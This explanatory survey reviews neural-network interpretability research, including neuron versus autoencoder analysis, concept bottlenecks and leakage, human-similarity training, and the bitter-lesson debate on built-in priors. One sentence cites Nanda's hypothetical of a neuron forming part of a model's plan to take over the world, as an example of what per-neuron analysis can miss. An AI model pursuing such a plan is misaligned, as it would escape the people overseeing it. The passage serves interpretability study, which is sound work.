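Researchers also moved from neurons to autoencoders when studying language models. Anthropic (2023) argued that a single neuron is not a natural unit of study because many neurons respond to mixtures of seemingly unrelated inputs. The standard example was a neuron in InceptionV1 that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers hoped sparse autoencoders would separate such mixtures, and one early success was a feature for "God" in a model with only 512 neurons.

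Larger models were harder to interpret. In *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, Scott Alexander (2026) describes how the optimism faded in 2024 and 2025, when methods that had worked on very simple models failed on real ones. Different teams decomposed the same model and got different results. A feature that seemed to mean "God" might respond to any vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text, or even to text with no logical connection to God. For practical jobs such as detecting lies, the new methods generally did no better than simpler ones.

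That disappointment did not necessarily mean the models themselves were hard to interpret. An autoencoder only approximates a model's activations, so it can introduce errors. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that a language model's own neurons describe its computations as sparsely as autoencoder features do. Researchers therefore don't need to train a second network to trace which parts of a model produce an answer.

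Nick Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, went much further in October 2026, arguing in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that most neurons are understandable and that researchers had misread the main evidence against this. In 2023, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI could interpret only about 1.7 per cent of a language model's neurons, even by its most generous measure. Cammarata's new estimate is for Qwen3-32B, an open language model with 32 billion parameters, and counts each neuron's positive and negative activations as separate "poles". Roughly 90 per cent of poles have one main job, about 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent remain unexplained. Cammarata reports similar results for models with trillions of parameters.

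On this account, the cat-and-car neuron detects a V shape. According to the Hindustan Times article *AI models may not be so opaque after all* (2026), it also responds to pool tables, but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. Other neurons seem to mix concepts because they have gradually come to respond to related ones. One first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

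Two further studies followed in November. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) had AI agents investigate neurons in another Qwen model and write short descriptions of them. Given a description, a separate model could distinguish text that activated the neuron from random text with 95 per cent accuracy. The researchers also switched neurons off and replaced their activity with a simulation based only on the descriptions, which repaired 73 per cent of the repairable damage. This is much better evidence that a description is faithful than asking people whether it sounds right, because a wrong description would not repair the model.

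*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, Anthropic, 2026) examines what neurons contribute to a model's output as well as what activates them. One neuron in a Llama model responds to two seemingly unrelated topics, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, but adds the name "John" in both cases. In the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1 per cent of the time or less, though it could still contribute different concepts in different contexts.

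### Better tools or better models?

The best evidence for the importance of tools comes from re-examining an old language model, GPT-2 XL. In 2023, Cammarata interpreted 1.7 per cent of its neurons. According to the Hindustan Times article, Cammarata, using modern AI tools, now finds one main meaning in about 70 per cent of a random sample of 500 neurons. The model had not changed, so neither scale nor a human prior in its training can explain the improvement.

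However, the standard had changed, so the rise from 1.7 to 90 per cent is not a like-for-like comparison, as Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *I Can See Everything* (2026). Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks Cammarata's definition of a neuron with a single meaning is too loose, according to *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* (IBTimes UK, 2026). A broad enough description can fit almost any set of examples, as "pointed things" fits cats, cars and pool tables. Testing a description's predictions guards against this to some extent, because a description that is too broad will wrongly predict that the neuron responds to many other inputs.

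Changing a model's architecture can also make it easier to interpret. When Cammarata first studied InceptionV1's last layer, almost none of its neurons were easy to interpret. After architectural changes, 99 to 100 per cent were, with no change in the network's size or training data. Engineers had introduced changes of this kind to help deep layers learn, not to make networks resemble human thinking. This is a counterexample to the strong reading of the 2019 claim, at least for individual neurons, although human labels may have helped here as well.

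Cammarata then trained versions of the improved network across a 300-fold range of sizes and found all of them broadly understandable. This tests scale more directly than comparing networks that differ in many ways. A small version might use one neuron for cars in general, while a large one has separate neurons for many specific kinds of car. Cammarata says the narrower neurons in larger models are easier to recognise, which fits the rising part of Olah's curve. But even the small versions were clear, so the confused middle stage seems to have come largely from poor architecture and weak tools. The essay is presented as a working hypothesis, and a blind test on outside participants, like the one Colin and colleagues ran, would make the claim more convincing.

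Better tools are also unlikely to account for all the differences between models. Colin and colleagues used the same type of autoencoder and the same tasks for all six networks and still found large differences. These might shrink if researchers studied the networks' own neurons with the newer methods, but nobody has shown this for DINOv2 or SigLIP.

Most of the successful descriptions apply to strong activations, just as people in the 2023 experiment did best on the most extreme pictures. When Tigges and colleagues removed the weakest 92.2 per cent of neuron activations, the model's loss rose by only 2.9 per cent, so weak activations seem to matter little on average, though they might still matter in unusual situations. The blogger testingthewaters (2026) argues in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* that how interpretable a model looks depends on the prompts researchers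 study, and that a major purpose of interpretability is to anticipate surprising behaviour in new situations.

Understanding each neuron also wouldn't be enough to understand the whole computation. In Nanda's example, a neuron for pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it is active together with a neuron for socks. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) describe a related difficulty in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*. Two features may each be interpretable and strongly connected to each other, yet never be active together on real text. Someone reading the weights would then infer a function that the connection doesn't have.

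Adversarial perturbations are a demanding test of these descriptions. If an imperceptible change to a photograph of a dog activates a neuron labelled "car", the label describes how the neuron behaves on ordinary photographs but omits the non-robust features it also responds to. Researchers could attack the improved InceptionV1 and check whether its labels still predict which neurons activate. If they don't, a network could have neurons that are easy to understand on ordinary photographs and still rely on the non-robust features that Ilyas and colleagues found in 2019.

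## How can human judgement be built into training, and what does it achieve?

Scale leaves gaps between models and people, and researchers have several methods to try to close them. The input they need from people ranges from a single number to a description of the wings and beak of every bird in a collection of photographs.

| Method | What people supply | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | A set of changes that shouldn't matter | Extra computation and some ordinary accuracy |
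| Similarity training | Judgements of which things are alike | Collecting the judgements |
| Attention matching | Maps of the parts of a picture that matter | Maps for many thousands of pictures |
| Concept bottleneck | Named concepts, marked on the training examples | Labelling, and accuracy if the list is incomplete |
| Choosing a level of abstraction | A choice between trained models | Training models at several levels |

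### Adversarial training as a prior

Adversarial training minimises the average loss after the worst permitted change δ to each input:

min over θ of E[max over δ in Δ of ℓ(θ; x + δ, y)].

Besides the labels, the only human information is Δ, the set of permitted changes.

Ilyas and colleagues worked out what this does in a simple case, where the inputs in each class follow a bell curve. The classes have means μ and −μ and share a covariance Σ, which records how much the inputs vary in each direction. Ordinary training learns to predict the class from the sign of xᵀΣ⁻¹μ. The Σ⁻¹ makes a small step count as a large one in any direction where the data hardly vary. But an adversary limited by Euclidean length can step equally far in every direction, and this mismatch makes the classifier vulnerable.

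Adversarial training still learns the correct means, but for a small enough limit ε it replaces Σ with

Σᵣ = ½Σ + (1/λ)I + √((1/λ)Σ + ¼Σ²),

where I, the identity matrix, represents equal variation in every direction. The number 1/λ is zero without an adversary and grows with ε. The classifier therefore blends the geometry of the data with the geometry people chose for the adversary.

Feature A from earlier has class means of ±1 and a standard deviation of 1, while feature B has class means of ±0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.02. The classifier weights each feature by its mean divided by its learned variance.

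| 1/λ | Learned variance of A | Learned variance of B | Weight of B relative to A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary training) | 1 | 0.0004 | 250 |
| 0.001 | 1.00 | 0.0019 | 54 |
| 0.01 | 1.02 | 0.012 | 8.4 |
| 0.1 | 1.19 | 0.107 | 1.1 |

The formula assumes a limit on the overall length of the change, so B's weight shrinks gradually instead of dropping to zero.

Blending also turns the weights towards the line that joins the two class means, along which B changes by only 0.1 for every change of 1 in A. Ilyas and colleagues suggest this is why the pixel changes that most affect a robust network's answer tend to look meaningful to people. However, their proof is for data that follow bell curves, and photographs have a much more complicated distribution.

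Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, tested how the prior affects real image networks. They adjusted one photograph until a network's activations for it nearly matched those for another. With an ordinary ResNet-50, the result usually still looked like the first photograph. With an adversarially trained ResNet-50, it resembled the second, even when they started from random noise or when the second photograph belonged to a class that was not in the training data. Closely matching the robust network's activations required changing the picture by far more than the ε used in training, so a rule about tiny changes had also affected how the network treated large ones.

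Engstrom and colleagues also adjusted images to maximise single activations. Ordinary networks mostly produced patterns that meant nothing to people, whereas the robust network produced recognisable things such as insect legs. The researchers did not measure how well people understood the networks, but Zimmermann and colleagues later did, and found a clear benefit only with synthetic images.

This kind of prior covers only the changes in Δ and can make a network worse at handling others. In one comparison, adversarial training reduced accuracy on foggy pictures from 85.7 to 55.3 per cent. Fog changes a picture smoothly over large areas, and the training had made the network more resistant to fine-grained changes but less resistant to smooth ones. To add a change such as fog to Δ, somebody has to think of it beforehand and specify mathematically what it may do to a picture. Even for the changes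 in Δ, scaling up adversarial training has brought slow gains on CIFAR-10.

### Teaching a model which things are alike

People can also show a model which things belong together, without saying why. The most developed method is AligNet, by Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, which *Nature* published in 2025. It has four steps:

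1. People see pictures of three objects and choose the odd one out. The objects come from THINGS, a collection of 1,854 kinds of object.
2. The researchers take a large image network trained on captioned pictures and learn a linear transformation of its activations, x′ = Wx + b, that reproduces people's choices. This network becomes the teacher.
3. They sort ImageNet photographs into clusters using the teacher's activations. They then draw two photographs from one cluster and one from another, and record how alike the teacher finds each pair. They can repeat this as often as they like without asking anyone else.
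4. They train other networks, the students, to give the same answers.

For each set of three photographs, the teacher assigns a probability p to each pair being the most alike, and the student assigns a probability q. The student minimises

Σ p · log(p/q) + λ‖θ* − θ‖²,

where θ* contains its original parameters. The second term discourages the student from forgetting what it already knew.

Suppose the teacher assigns probabilities of 0.67 to the pair lizard and dog, 0.24 to lizard and fern, and 0.09 to dog and fern. A student that swaps the first two probabilities has a loss of about 0.44, which falls to zero as its probabilities approach the teacher's. In a similar real case, a standard image classifier placed lizards near some plants and fruits because their textures, colours or backgrounds were similar, and AligNet training moved them closer to other animals.

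To test the results, Muttenthaler and colleagues collected new odd-one-out choices from 473 people. Guessing would be right a third of the time.

| Comparison | Students before | Students after | Agreement between people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between broad categories | 36.1–57.4% | 65.7–68.6% | 61.9% |
| Within one category | 46.0–62.9% | 58.9–62.9% | 65.9% |

On broad categories, the students' scores are higher than the agreement between people because the correct answer is the majority's choice, and individuals often disagree with the majority. The students' uncertainty also became more like people's. On broad categories, its correlation with people's response times rose from at most 0.18 to about 0.5. Two Gemini models from 2025 or earlier, trained on images and text together, did at most slightly better than the best of the original image networks and substantially worse than the AligNet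 students.

The training also helped with ordinary tasks. When the networks learned new classes from a single labelled example each, accuracy improved in 32 of 40 cases. Accuracy also rose consistently on four tests of distribution shift, in which the training and test pictures show different subtypes of the same category. On ImageNet-A, a set of unaltered photographs that networks tend to misclassify, it rose by up to 9.5 percentage points. None of these tests used adversarial perturbations, so they don't show whether human similarity judgements protect a network from attack.

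Once the human judgements have been collected, the method needs minimal computing power, according to the Max Planck Society's *Artificial intelligence that mimics human thinking*. This is partly because the teacher had already learned the necessary information from a large collection of captioned pictures. A linear transformation can only rearrange the information in the teacher's activations, and human judgement determined which parts of it should count most. This supports the view that ordinary training doesn't organise concepts as people do, but also the view that large models already contain most of what they need.

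Disagreement between people is harder to handle. Muttenthaler and colleagues' earlier method used only the choice each person made, while AligNet also estimates how uncertain people are and trains the model to reproduce that uncertainty. This works well when everyone finds a case difficult. But if half of the people are sure a whale belongs with fish and the other half are sure it belongs with mammals, the model learns to be undecided, which is neither group's view. Muttenthaler and colleagues acknowledge that judgements may differ systematically between individuals and cultures, and that human judgement is often flawed, so matching it perfectly may not be desirable.

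### Matching where people look

A person and a neural network can both recognise a shovel in a picture but rely on different parts of the picture. Fel, Felipe and colleagues (2022), in *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans*, trained networks to rely on the same parts as people. Their data came from ClickMe, an online game in which a player uncovers the most important parts of a picture to help a neural network recognise the object. The game had produced maps of these parts for 196,499 ImageNet pictures. Players tended to pick animals' faces and the parts of objects that matter for using them, such as a shovel's blade.

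To make a comparable map for a network, the researchers calculated how strongly each pixel affects its output. They compared 84 networks with people, on a scale where 100 per cent equals the agreement between two groups of players. The highest score was 38 per cent. Beyond a certain point, more accurate networks matched people less well, and the most accurate one, at 85.8 per cent on ImageNet, scored 22 per cent. Half of the networks did no better than a single average map, used for every picture, that mostly favoured the centre.

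The researchers then added a penalty to the training objective:

task loss + λ₁ Σᵢ ‖Mᵢ − Hᵢ‖ + λ₂ Σθ².

Here Hᵢ is the human map and Mᵢ the network's map, both blurred to level i. Before comparing them, the researchers rescale both maps and keep only areas of above-average importance. The last term is a standard penalty that keeps the parameters small. For pictures without a human map, training uses only the task loss.

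With this penalty, a vision transformer's match with people rose from 28.7 to 72.6 per cent, and its accuracy on ImageNet improved by 4 per cent. Two of the other three networks also gained accuracy, while the third barely changed. So the apparent trade-off between accuracy and similarity to people was avoidable, at least for networks of this size.

A separate experiment is more informative than map scores, since a network trained to produce human-like maps will score well on them. 199 people had about half a second to decide whether a partly hidden picture contained an animal, and they did better when they could see more of the important area. As more of the picture became visible, the trained networks' accuracy improved in a more human-like way, although nobody had trained them for this.

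Fel and colleagues had not tried the method on a model as large as CLIP, and they suspected that doing so might require more human maps. The method may not make models easier to interpret. When Colin and colleagues compared six networks in 2026, those that attended to the same regions as people were not significantly easier to understand.

### Predicting named concepts first

Human judgement can also enter training as named concepts, which similarity judgements and attention maps do not provide. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) describes a model that must predict these concepts before it predicts the label. One part of the model, g, turns a photograph of a bird, x, into scores for attributes such as wing colour and beak shape. The other part, f, takes only those scores as input and predicts the species, so the answer is f(g(x)). A user can read the scores, correct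 one and see whether the answer changes.

Koh and colleagues compared three ways of training the two parts. In independent training, f learns from the true concepts. In sequential training, g learns first and f then learns from its predictions. In joint training, both learn together by minimising

L(label) + λ · Σ L(concept),

where λ determines how much the concepts matter. The bird dataset has 11,788 photographs of 200 species and 112 attributes. For a second test, the researchers pasted the birds onto new backgrounds. During training, each species always appeared in one kind of place, but during testing they shuffled the places.

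| Model | Error on ordinary photographs | Error after backgrounds change |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, no concepts | 17.5% | 62.7% |
| Joint | 19.9% | 48.2% |
| Sequential | 24.3% | 49.6% |
| Independent | 24.0% | 48.2% |

The concepts made the model less dependent on backgrounds because many species share an attribute such as black wings. Black wings therefore appeared against many backgrounds in the training pictures, even though each species appeared against only one. An explicit human prior partly solved this version of the cow-and-grass problem without any new photographs. An error of 48 per cent is still poor, however, and Koh and colleagues stress that the benefit depends on which concepts people choose.

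They also tested the method on 36,369 knee X-rays, with ten concepts that radiologists use to grade arthritis. There, the joint and sequential models were slightly more accurate than the standard one, and the sequential model matched the standard model's accuracy with about a quarter of the data. Giving a model the true values of two concepts lowered its typical error from more than 0.4 of a grade to about 0.3.

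Koh and colleagues tested whether concepts could be found in a standard model after training, by fitting linear classifiers to its activations. On the bird photographs, the classifiers got 9 per cent of the attributes wrong, compared with 3 per cent for the bottleneck models. Even if the classifiers had been accurate, they would not have let a user change one concept and see the effect on the model's answer.

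The main drawback is the labelling required, and the labels can be unreliable. The bird labels were noisy, so Koh and colleagues gave every member of a species the attributes recorded for most of its photographs. For example, if most crows in the data were labelled as having black wings, all crows were given that label.

### What leaks through the bottleneck

Ilyas and colleagues warned against making explanations of a finished model look more human, because this hides features that the model uses. Concept bottlenecks impose human concepts during training instead, but they can still hide such features, because a concept score can carry more information than its name suggests. Researchers call this leakage.

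Suppose four bird species are equally common and two of them have black wings. Knowing whether a bird has black wings then gives one bit of information about its species. If the model's scores for "black wings" are 0.1 and 0.2 for the two species without them, and 0.8 and 0.9 for the two with them, every score is on the correct side of 0.5, so the concept looks perfectly accurate. But the exact score identifies the species, which takes two bits. A user who sees only that the model predicted black wings misses the second bit, while the rest of the model can use it.

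Leakage is common enough to make the original promise doubtful. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) traced concept predictions back to the pixels and found that they did not correspond to anything meaningful in the pictures. Koh and colleagues had already found that when joint training gave the concepts too little weight, correcting them made the X-ray grades slightly less accurate.

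One possible remedy is to round every score to 0 or 1 before predicting the label, as in the "hard" models that *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes. Rounding would remove the extra bit in the example. To measure leakage, Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025) define two measures in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, one for leaked information about the label and one for leaked information about other concepts. *Concept Labels Are Not Enough* (2025) instead tests a model by changing its concept values. Correct values should improve the answer and wrong ones should make it worse, but a model that bypasses its concepts will respond less to both.

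Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, argues that trying to eliminate leakage is a mistake because lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete. For example, a model can't recognise reptiles reliably if its list omits scales. When the list for the bird photographs contained only 22 attributes, a model with very little leakage identified 47.6 per cent of species correctly. A model with the same 22 attributes and 500 extra unnamed activations reached 73.3 per cent, and predicted the named attributes almost as well as the first model.

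When a model also has unnamed activations, correcting its named concepts often has little effect on its answers. To prevent this, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a training penalty for wrong answers when the true concepts replace the predicted ones. The penalty favours using the named concepts where they help and the unnamed activations for the rest. With it, correcting the concepts improved the answers. For each species, the penalised model's five most heavily weighted inputs included, on average, 4.3 of the low-leakage model's top five. Two low-leakage models trained from different random seeds shared 4.5, while a leaky model trained without the penalty shared only 2.0 with the low-leakage one.

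This is a strong reply to the claim that leakage always makes corrections useless, but it is less convincing on interpretability. The overlap shows that the model uses the named concepts in much the usual way, but not how much of any particular answer comes from the 500 unnamed activations. The difference of nearly 26 percentage points suggests that these activations often matter a lot. Espinosa Zarlenga responds that a partial explanation is still useful, and that a low-leakage model with the same short list explains no more and is wrong more often. But in a model with no leakage, the named concepts would completely determine the answer, so a user could at least see why it was wrong.

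The experiment also shows how much performance a model loses when it can use only concepts that people have listed. Longer lists reduce this loss, but they require more labelling, and some useful patterns may have no name.

### Checking a model against a human hierarchy

Human categories also form levels, from oak to tree to plant. *Abstraction Alignment* (Boggust, Bang et al., 2025) uses these levels to examine a finished model rather than to train it. For each broader category, the method adds up the probabilities a classifier gives to the specific classes within it.

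Suppose a classifier assigns 60, 20 and 20 per cent to three classes, so its uncertainty is 1.37 bits. If the classes are oak, maple and willow, the uncertainty falls to zero at the level of "tree", because all the probability belongs to trees. If the classes are elephant, mushroom and bus, the uncertainty stays at 1.37 bits. The average fall over many pictures measures how well the model's confusions fit the human hierarchy.

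A small network was trained on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes in 20 groups. Combining its predictions for babies, boys, girls, men and women into the group "people" removed 74 per cent of its uncertainty about pictures of them. But most of the network's mistakes went beyond harmless mix-ups within a group. In about half of its mistakes, it spread its probability over at least four unrelated concepts.

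Some mismatches came from flaws in the hierarchy. It puts sharks with fish, and whales and dolphins with aquatic mammals, but a picture of 32 by 32 pixels rarely shows the difference. It also requires exactly five classes in every group, which splits vehicles into two arbitrary sets. Training the network to follow this hierarchy would have taught it these flaws. Boggust and colleagues asked four medical coding experts to compare hospital records with the World Health Organization's classification of diseases. The comparison also revealed problems in the classification, some of which the organisation had recently fixed. Comparing a model with human concepts before imposing them can therefore show whether the model or the concepts need correcting.

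### Choosing how coarse the categories should be

The right level of detail also depends on the task, since a birdwatcher needs "goldfinch" while a child may need only "yellow bird". In *Human-Guided Complexity-Controlled Abstractions*, Peng, Tucker and colleagues (2023) let people choose the level. Their network assigns each picture to one of a limited set of learned prototypes. During training, they gradually increase a penalty that makes the network use fewer prototypes, and they save copies along the way for people to choose from. On pictures of clothing, the early copies had separate prototypes for two types of handbag, while later ones merged T-shirts, pullovers, coats, shirts and dresses.

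They then gave each copy a new task, sorting the clothes into tops, shoes and everything else, with one labelled example of each group. Copies with too many prototypes learned slowly, and copies with too few could not tell the groups apart. The best copy sorted about 70 per cent of the clothes correctly.

In a study with 80 participants, people who saw the prototypes picked the best of four copies 55 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for those who saw only a graph of the network's error. People did no better than chance with the prototypes of a different architecture, so they could judge the copies only when they could understand the prototypes.

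The advantage depended on having very little data. With up to five labelled examples per class, automatic methods did not reliably find the best copy. With 50, taking the most detailed copy worked almost as well as choosing the right level of detail.

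## Do hand-designed assumptions keep their advantage as data grows?

In Peng and colleagues' experiment, human judgement stopped helping much once there were plenty of labelled examples. If every human prior loses its value like this, priors only save time until there is enough data to do without them.

### The bitter lesson

Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, argues that this has happened throughout the history of AI. The essay's argument rests on four historical observations:

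1. Researchers have often tried to build knowledge into their systems.
2. This always helps in the short term, and researchers find it satisfying.
3. In the long run, it stops bringing improvements and can even hold back progress.
4. The breakthrough eventually comes from an opposing approach, which scales up computation through search and learning.

Sutton's argument also assumes that computation will keep getting exponentially cheaper, though most researchers design systems as if they will never have more of it. He accepts that built-in knowledge and computation need not conflict in principle. But he argues that in practice, time spent on one is not spent on the other, and built-in knowledge tends to complicate systems in ways that make them harder to scale up.

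Sutton's examples come from games, speech and vision. Most computer chess researchers had relied on human understanding of the game, but a program based on massive search beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Search succeeded in Go about 20 years later, in programs that also learned by playing themselves. In a 1970s speech recognition competition, statistical models beat systems built on knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract. Sutton concludes that people should build only general methods for discovering things into AI, not their own simple ideas about space, objects or symmetries.

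These examples are all about performance, such as who wins a game or how well a system recognises speech. They don't show whether a system withstands small changes chosen to fool it, or whether anyone can understand how it works. Sutton treats the defeated chess researchers as bad losers for complaining that brute-force search was not how people play, but their complaint matters to anyone who needs to understand the program's moves. The essay's account of vision also fits its conclusion poorly, because Sutton notes that modern image networks still use convolution and certain invariances, which are assumptions about space and symmetry.

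### The case for built-in structure

Marcus replies that the successes Sutton cites come from closed-ended problems. The rules of Go determine who wins, so a program can generate as many practice games as it needs. Nobody could have generated comparable practice for the Apollo 13 crew, who had to improvise an air filter on a damaged spacecraft.

Marcus proposes combining deep learning with explicit knowledge, reasoning and cognitive models. A cognitive model records which things exist, what they are like and how they relate, and the system updates it as new information arrives, much as a video game keeps track of each character's position and health. Marcus predicted that systems without such models would "forever resemble GPT-2", a language model from 2019. Asked to continue a story about clothes left at the dry cleaner's, GPT-2 wrote that they were "at my mom's house". It also wrote that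 if two of six frogs leave a log and three more arrive, there are seventeen.

Today's language models easily answer questions like these, although nobody has hand-coded a record of the laundry or the frogs. This is evidence against the claim that people must build in a mechanism for keeping track of the world. A reliable system may still need such a mechanism, but a network might learn it.

Brenden Lake and colleagues made a related argument in 2017, based on how little data people need to learn. According to Kumar and colleagues, many researchers think the ability to learn quickly from a few examples and generalise systematically beyond them is among the clearest differences between people and deep networks. Some developmental psychologists attribute children's fast learning to innate assumptions about objects, agents and space. This explanation is easier to test than a general claim about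 common sense, because researchers can vary both what they build into a network and how much data they train it on.

### Convolution against transformers

The best-documented test concerns convolution. A convolutional network applies the same small filters to every part of a picture, so its design assumes that neighbouring pixels are related and that a pattern can appear anywhere. A vision transformer instead cuts the picture into square patches and lets every patch exchange information with every other. It starts with almost no information about which patches are adjacent.

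Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) concluded in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* that "large scale training trumps inductive bias". They trained transformers and convolutional networks on random subsets of a Google collection of 303 million labelled images. With 9 million images, a small transformer did much worse than ResNet-50, a convolutional network that took about as much computation to run. With 90 million or more, the transformer did better, and a larger pair showed the same reversal. The best transformer trained on the whole collection scored 88.55 per cent on ImageNet, compared with 87.54 per cent for BiT, a large convolutional network, and used about a quarter of the computation.

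The transformers learned much of what is built into convolution. Each patch has an adjustable code for its position, and after training, nearby patches had similar codes, which clearly reflected the picture's rows and columns. Replacing these codes with hand-designed two-dimensional ones brought no significant gain. Some units in the early layers also learned to draw only on nearby patches, much as a convolutional filter does. This was less pronounced when a convolutional network came before the transformer, presumably because that network had already combined information from nearby parts of the picture.

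But convolutional networks had not reached their limit at the crossover. *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale* (Smith, Brock and colleagues, 2023) trained a purely convolutional design called NFNet on about 4 billion labelled images, compared it with published transformers, and estimated how much computation each would need on the same type of chip.

| Network | Design | Training images | Chip-core hours | ImageNet accuracy |
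|---|---|---|---|---|
| NFNet-F7+ | Convolution | about 4 billion | 110,000 | 90.4% |
| ViT-g/14 | Transformer | about 3 billion | 120,000 | 90.2% |
| SoViT-400m/14 | Transformer | about 3 billion | 130,000 | 90.3% |
| ViT-G/14 | Transformer | about 3 billion | 280,000 | 90.45% |

The best NFNet without extra data scored 86.8 per cent, so scale mattered far more than the choice between the two designs. Smith and colleagues therefore say that their result "reinforces the bitter lesson". The result also contradicts Sutton's third observation, at least for this prior, because convolution no longer helped but did not hurt accuracy either. The network in *CoAtNet* (2021), which combines the two designs, reached 90.88 per cent after training on the 3 billion images, slightly above the best transformer in the table.

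Other differences probably contributed to the size of the original gap as well. *A ConvNet for the 2020s* (2022) gradually updated an older convolutional network with design choices borrowed from transformers, while keeping it fully convolutional. The resulting network competed well with transformers on accuracy, scalability and standard tests of robustness. However, neither design protects against adversarial perturbations, because assuming that a pattern can appear anywhere does not exclude non-robust patterns.

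### What a prior is worth in examples

The rule for updating odds, which the photographs of cows illustrated earlier, gives a rough way to measure how much data a prior saves. Suppose a prior multiplies the odds in favour of the right hypothesis by K, and each training example multiplies them by r. The prior is then worth n examples, where rⁿ = K, so

n = log K / log r.

The table shows the value of a prior that improves the odds by a factor of 1,000.

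| Effect of one example on the odds (r) | Examples the prior is worth |
|---|---|
| 19 | 2.3 |
| 1.1 | 72 |
| 1.001 | about 6,900 |
| 1 | No number is enough |

Photographs contain plenty of evidence that neighbouring pixels belong together, so a large but finite number of extra photographs can make up for the lack of convolution. More data can therefore replace a prior that only reduces how much data a model needs. But if every cow in a collection stands on grass and the background predicts the label perfectly, more photographs of the same kind can't show whether the model should rely on the animal or the background. Replacing a prior that settles this choice takes different data, such as photographs of cows on other backgrounds.

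The boundary is less sharp in practice than in the table. If it would take a trillion examples to replace a prior and only a billion exist, developers might as well treat the prior as irreplaceable.

### What a child sees

The networks in these comparisons saw far more labelled pictures than any child. In *Learning high-level visual representations from a child's perspective without strong inductive biases*, Orhan and Lake (2023) used more realistic training data, 472 hours of video from head cameras that three children wore for one or two hours a week between the ages of about 6 and 31 months. They trained vision transformers on this video without labels, mainly by rewarding similar outputs for altered versions of the same frame.

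To test what the networks had learned, the researchers froze them and added at most one trainable layer for each of nine tasks, such as recognising objects or outlining them. The table gives average scores as a percentage of the same network's score when trained on all of ImageNet.

| Training data | Relative score |
|---|---|
| None (random starting values) | 18.6 |
| One child, 194 hours | 69.7 |
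| All three children, 472 hours | 70.2 |
| Adults' head cameras, 200 hours | 65.6 |
| Short YouTube clips, 200 hours | 74.5 |
| One-tenth of ImageNet | 69.7 |

The networks learned broad categories without any built-in assumptions about objects or agents. ImageNet classes such as dogs, birds and vehicles tended to form separate clusters, although no labels grouped the images this way during training. This is good evidence that a child's experience contains enough information to learn useful visual categories, even if real children also have innate help.

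The networks trained on children's video depended more on backgrounds and surface details than one trained on all of ImageNet. Networks trained on small parts of ImageNet had a similar weakness. Orhan and Lake suggest that learning to separate an object from its background may require seeing objects against many varied backgrounds, and a toddler spends most of the day in the same few rooms. Training on video from all three children instead of one provided 2.4 times as many hours but raised the score by only half a point. Training on about the same number of hours of more varied YouTube clips gave a somewhat better score than the single child's video. The standard errors are around 6 to 8 points, so these differences are only suggestive, but they fit the view that variety matters more than quantity.

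It is hard to judge from this study how much innate structure children need, because the recordings amount to only a few weeks of visual experience and a camera doesn't capture what a child touches, hears or decides to look at. *Self-supervised learning through the eyes of a child* (2020), an earlier study of the same kind, left open how much closer networks would come to what children learn if the recordings were larger and richer. The training objective also still contains a small human prior, because people chose which changes to a frame the network should ignore.

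### Physics without built-in objects

Infants expect a toy behind a screen to go on existing, and psychologists have proposed that such expectations depend on an innate notion of an object. Some AI researchers have therefore built structured models, which use a hand-coded representation of the scene. *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* (2025) tested whether a model can do without one. V-JEPA, a video model, learns by predicting missing parts of ordinary videos. It predicts its own internal summary of the missing part instead of every pixel, and its training doesn't specify that the summary should describe objects.

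The test uses violation of expectation, a method from infant psychology. V-JEPA receives two videos, one physically possible and one impossible, and its answer counts as correct if the impossible one is harder for it to predict. V-JEPA identified the impossible video 98 per cent of the time on the IntPhys benchmark, where guessing would score 50 per cent, but only 62 per cent of the time on another benchmark, InfLevel.

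The researchers also varied the training data, the model's size and the prediction task. All three affected the scores, but every version did significantly better than chance, including a model with 115 million parameters and one trained on a week of unique video. So a model can learn the expectations that IntPhys tests without hand-coded objects or an enormous amount of data. The InfLevel score is too low to support the same conclusion about intuitive physics in general.

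Video probably contains better evidence about objects than separate photographs do. When a ball rolls behind a box and comes out the other side, a model can predict its return if it represents the hidden ball as still existing. In the formula, video therefore has a higher r for this question.

### Biases taught by designed tasks

People can also give a network a bias by choosing its training tasks. In meta-learning, a network trains on many small tasks with a common structure so that it learns new tasks of that kind quickly. The architecture can stay general, but the bias is still an explicit human prior because people design the tasks.

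In 2023, Lake and Marco Baroni used meta-learning to teach a network systematic generalisation, the ability to combine familiar parts in new ways. After training on a long series of small invented languages, the network could interpret new combinations of made-up words about as systematically as people. In 2025, Thomas McCoy and Thomas Griffiths used meta-learning to transfer a Bayesian model's preferences to a network. They drew many artificial languages from the Bayesian model's prior and trained the network to learn each one from a few examples. The network could then learn formal patterns from little data, and it also learned aspects of English syntax from ordinary sentences. English text itself contains evidence about syntax, so the advantage of the transferred preferences should shrink as the amount of text grows.

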